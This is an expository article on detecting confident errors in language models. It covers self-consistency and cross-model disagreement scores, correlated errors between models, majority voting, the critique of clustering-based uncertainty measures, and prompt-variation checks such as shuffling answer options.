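If a mistake belongs to one model, comparing its answers with those of other models should expose it. A 2025 workshop paper, *Uncovering Confident Failures*, turns this idea into a score. Let *S*<sub>self</sub> be the average similarity between two answers from the same model, and *S*<sub>cross</sub> the average similarity between one of its answers and one from another model. Both run from 0 to 1 in this simplified version. The score adds disagreement within the model to the extra disagreement between models:

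$$\underbrace{(1-S_{\text{self}})}_{\text{within the model}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{self}}-S_{\text{cross}})}_{\text{between models}} = 1-S_{\text{cross}}$$

The model's similarity to itself cancels out, so the total depends only on how much its answers differ from the other models' answers. These invented cases show what each of the two parts adds.

| Case | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
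| One model repeats a wrong answer and the others give the right one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Every model splits evenly between Elsa and Anna | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Every model repeats the same wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. A score that combined disagreement within one model and disagreement between models predicted errors better than disagreement within one model alone. When a model's sampled answers agreed with each other, the other models disagreed with them more often if they were wrong. The choice of models matters because, as the paper points out, near-copies of a model would agree with it even when it was wrong.

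The case in the last row of the table is the main weakness of this approach, and it is common in practice. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, as did more accurate models from different companies. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because question writers try to make wrong options tempting.

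Tan and colleagues measured agreement differently and got a figure that seems to conflict with these. They found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. That percentage includes questions that the larger Llama model answered correctly, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also used questions without answer options, which allowed a wider range of wrong answers.

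In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining sampled answers improves accuracy on yes/no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They drew 25 samples from each of five open models and also pooled all 125 votes. None of the five methods they used to combine answers consistently beat a single sample. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, voting raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 74% to 80%, but three of the other four models gained less than half a percentage point or became slightly less accurate. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

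In another test, models had to choose A, B, C or D in response to random strings of 32 characters. Some pairs of models still agreed more than chance would predict, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Since these strings have no right answer, shared knowledge can't explain the agreement.

The test may be less favourable to polling than it appears. Yes/no questions have only one wrong answer, so two wrong models always agree, yet the paper calls these questions the most favourable case. The forecasting questions were about events after the models' training, so the models may have had little useful information to combine. There were also only 35 expert questions.

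Polling different models can work well when many wrong answers are possible. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve each problem once, and used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions from Qwen3-235B. On 30 AIME problems, this chose a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a vote among the 12 solutions. On GPQA-Diamond, the rate rose only from 33.3% to 35.9%, which could be due to chance.

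Liu also gives a formula for the share of questions on which a whole panel will agree on one wrong answer:

$$\text{floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

*M* is the number of models, *a* is their average accuracy and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The product gives the chance that all the models are wrong, and *s* is the chance that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer. For four models that are each right 70% of the time, the chance that all are wrong is 0.8% if their errors are independent, 4.2% if *ρ* is 0.2 and 12.3% if *ρ* is 0.5. If *ρ* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.7, the chance that all four give the same wrong answer is at least 3%. In the experiments, all the models agreed on a wrong answer for none of the AIME problems, 3% of the GPQA-Diamond questions and 14.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions.

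A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Occasionally, models agree on an answer that is marked wrong only because the answer key is mistaken. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models tested had apparently answered incorrectly. On seven of these, at least 36 models gave the same answer, and flaws in the test caused some of that agreement. Studies of shared error therefore count some correct answers as mistakes.

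### The argument that these methods only cluster answers

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, object to the whole approach because semantic entropy and similarity-based scores depend only on how the sampled answers group together. These scores use no information about the world, so a tight group shows only that the answers are alike, not that they are true. They extend the argument to methods that ask a model whether its own answer is true, which they interpret as clustering the model's internal states. This is a looser use of "clustering", as they partly acknowledge.

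It also argues that the results depend too much on the chosen method. In one dataset, semantic entropy and the model's own judgement were each used to select the most uncertain 10% of questions. Only about 15% of the questions on one list were also on the other (an overlap score of 0.08), compared with the 10% expected by chance.

Chen, Da and colleagues want researchers to test these scores on confident errors and to report how many of those errors the scores detect when false alarms are very rare. They also recommend checking individual claims against outside sources. They exclude comparisons between separately trained models from the criticism, although errors that the models share limit those comparisons too.

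Whether the answers are true matters less for detecting ambiguity. Someone looking for a second reading wants to know whether the answers form separate groups, and may not need to know which group is correct. But if every sample is based on the same reading, the method misses the ambiguity, much as it misses an error that every sample shares.

### When agreement is still informative

Defenders of these methods reply that agreement does separate right answers from wrong ones on standard tests, and Althoubi's results support them. The entropy of eight sampled answers predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88, depending on the model. When a model answered a problem correctly in most of its samples, voting produced a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time. Chen, Da and colleagues respond that easy cases dominate such averages and hide the confident errors that matter most.

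Both claims can be true, because the value of agreement depends on how common stable right answers are compared with stable wrong ones. In the earlier example, unanimous agreement was 87.5% reliable because there were 70 stable right answers and 10 stable wrong ones. With 40 of each, it would be 50% reliable. Agreement is therefore good evidence on topics where the model is usually right, but poor evidence on questions chosen because models find them hard. It is also stronger evidence when wrong answers can differ from one another, though long reasoning makes them coincide more often.

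On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses set a further limit. Althoubi considers a model that knows some answers and guesses evenly on the rest. If its accuracy is *a* and there are *c* options, the share of questions it knows is

$$K = \frac{a-1/c}{1-1/c}, \qquad \text{highest possible AUROC} = \frac{K}{a}+\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{K}{a}\right)$$

*K*/*a* is the share of right answers that the model knew. The rest are lucky guesses, which no score based on the model's output can distinguish from unlucky ones. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, which implies that it knew 18.1% of the answers and that more than half of its right answers were guesses. The highest possible AUROC was therefore 0.735, so the actual AUROC of 0.605 was less poor than it looks.

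A user can estimate how reliable agreement is by checking the model's unanimous answers to a few dozen similar questions against a trusted source. For questions that might be ambiguous, an answer should count as right only if it fits the reading the asker intended.

### Shuffling, rewording and changing the prompt

Resampling a prompt changes only the random draws. Varying how the question is presented as well can reveal when answers agree because of an irrelevant detail in the presentation. This often requires no extra samples. For example, 20 samples of one prompt can be replaced with five samples of each of four versions.

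**Shuffling the options** tests for a preference for certain letters or positions. If a model always chooses C, twenty samples with the options in one order will agree completely. If the four options rotate so that each appears once in every position, with five samples per order, each option will get five votes and the entropy will rise from 0 to 1.39 nats. This test requires converting each letter back into the option it stood for before counting. Otherwise, a model that always picks the same option will appear inconsistent.

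Ding tested 48 GPQA-Diamond questions with the answer options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever option was there. After shuffling, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, although the samples were too small to be sure the drop was real. Avoiding D doesn't obviously explain the fall, because the right answers were evenly spread over the four letters in the original order.

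Some researchers now shuffle the answer options in their tests. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports accuracy on GPQA-Diamond averaged over ten orders. Further training improved Qwen3-4B less when measured this way than when measured with a single order.

**Rewording the question** can expose both false agreement and false disagreement. If two wordings with the same meaning each produce unanimous but different answers, the agreement depended on the wording. Rare words or tangled syntax can cause false disagreement, a problem that *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* (2025) calls surface form uncertainty. If the answers vary for the original question but agree after a plainer rewording, the phrasing probably caused the spread. A person should check that the rewording hasn't removed an ambiguity, which would also make the answers agree.

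**Changing the prompt** tests whether the instructions caused the agreement. This could mean removing an instruction to give only the answer, replacing the worked examples, or asking for reasoning. In Ding's data, asking GPT-4.1 mini for a chain of thought reduced the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for at least one participant on half of the questions, and for every participant on 28%. Different prompts may explain part of that gap, but on average only two or three people ran each question, and more runs might have lowered the share of questions it got confidently wrong for everyone.

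None of these checks will detect a wrong answer that the model repeats however the question is worded. Zhang, Tang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that varying the prompts doesn't raise the limit on what majority voting can achieve, because the errors remain correlated. Catching those errors requires information from outside the models, such as a reliable document, a test that runs the code, or a person who knows the answer.
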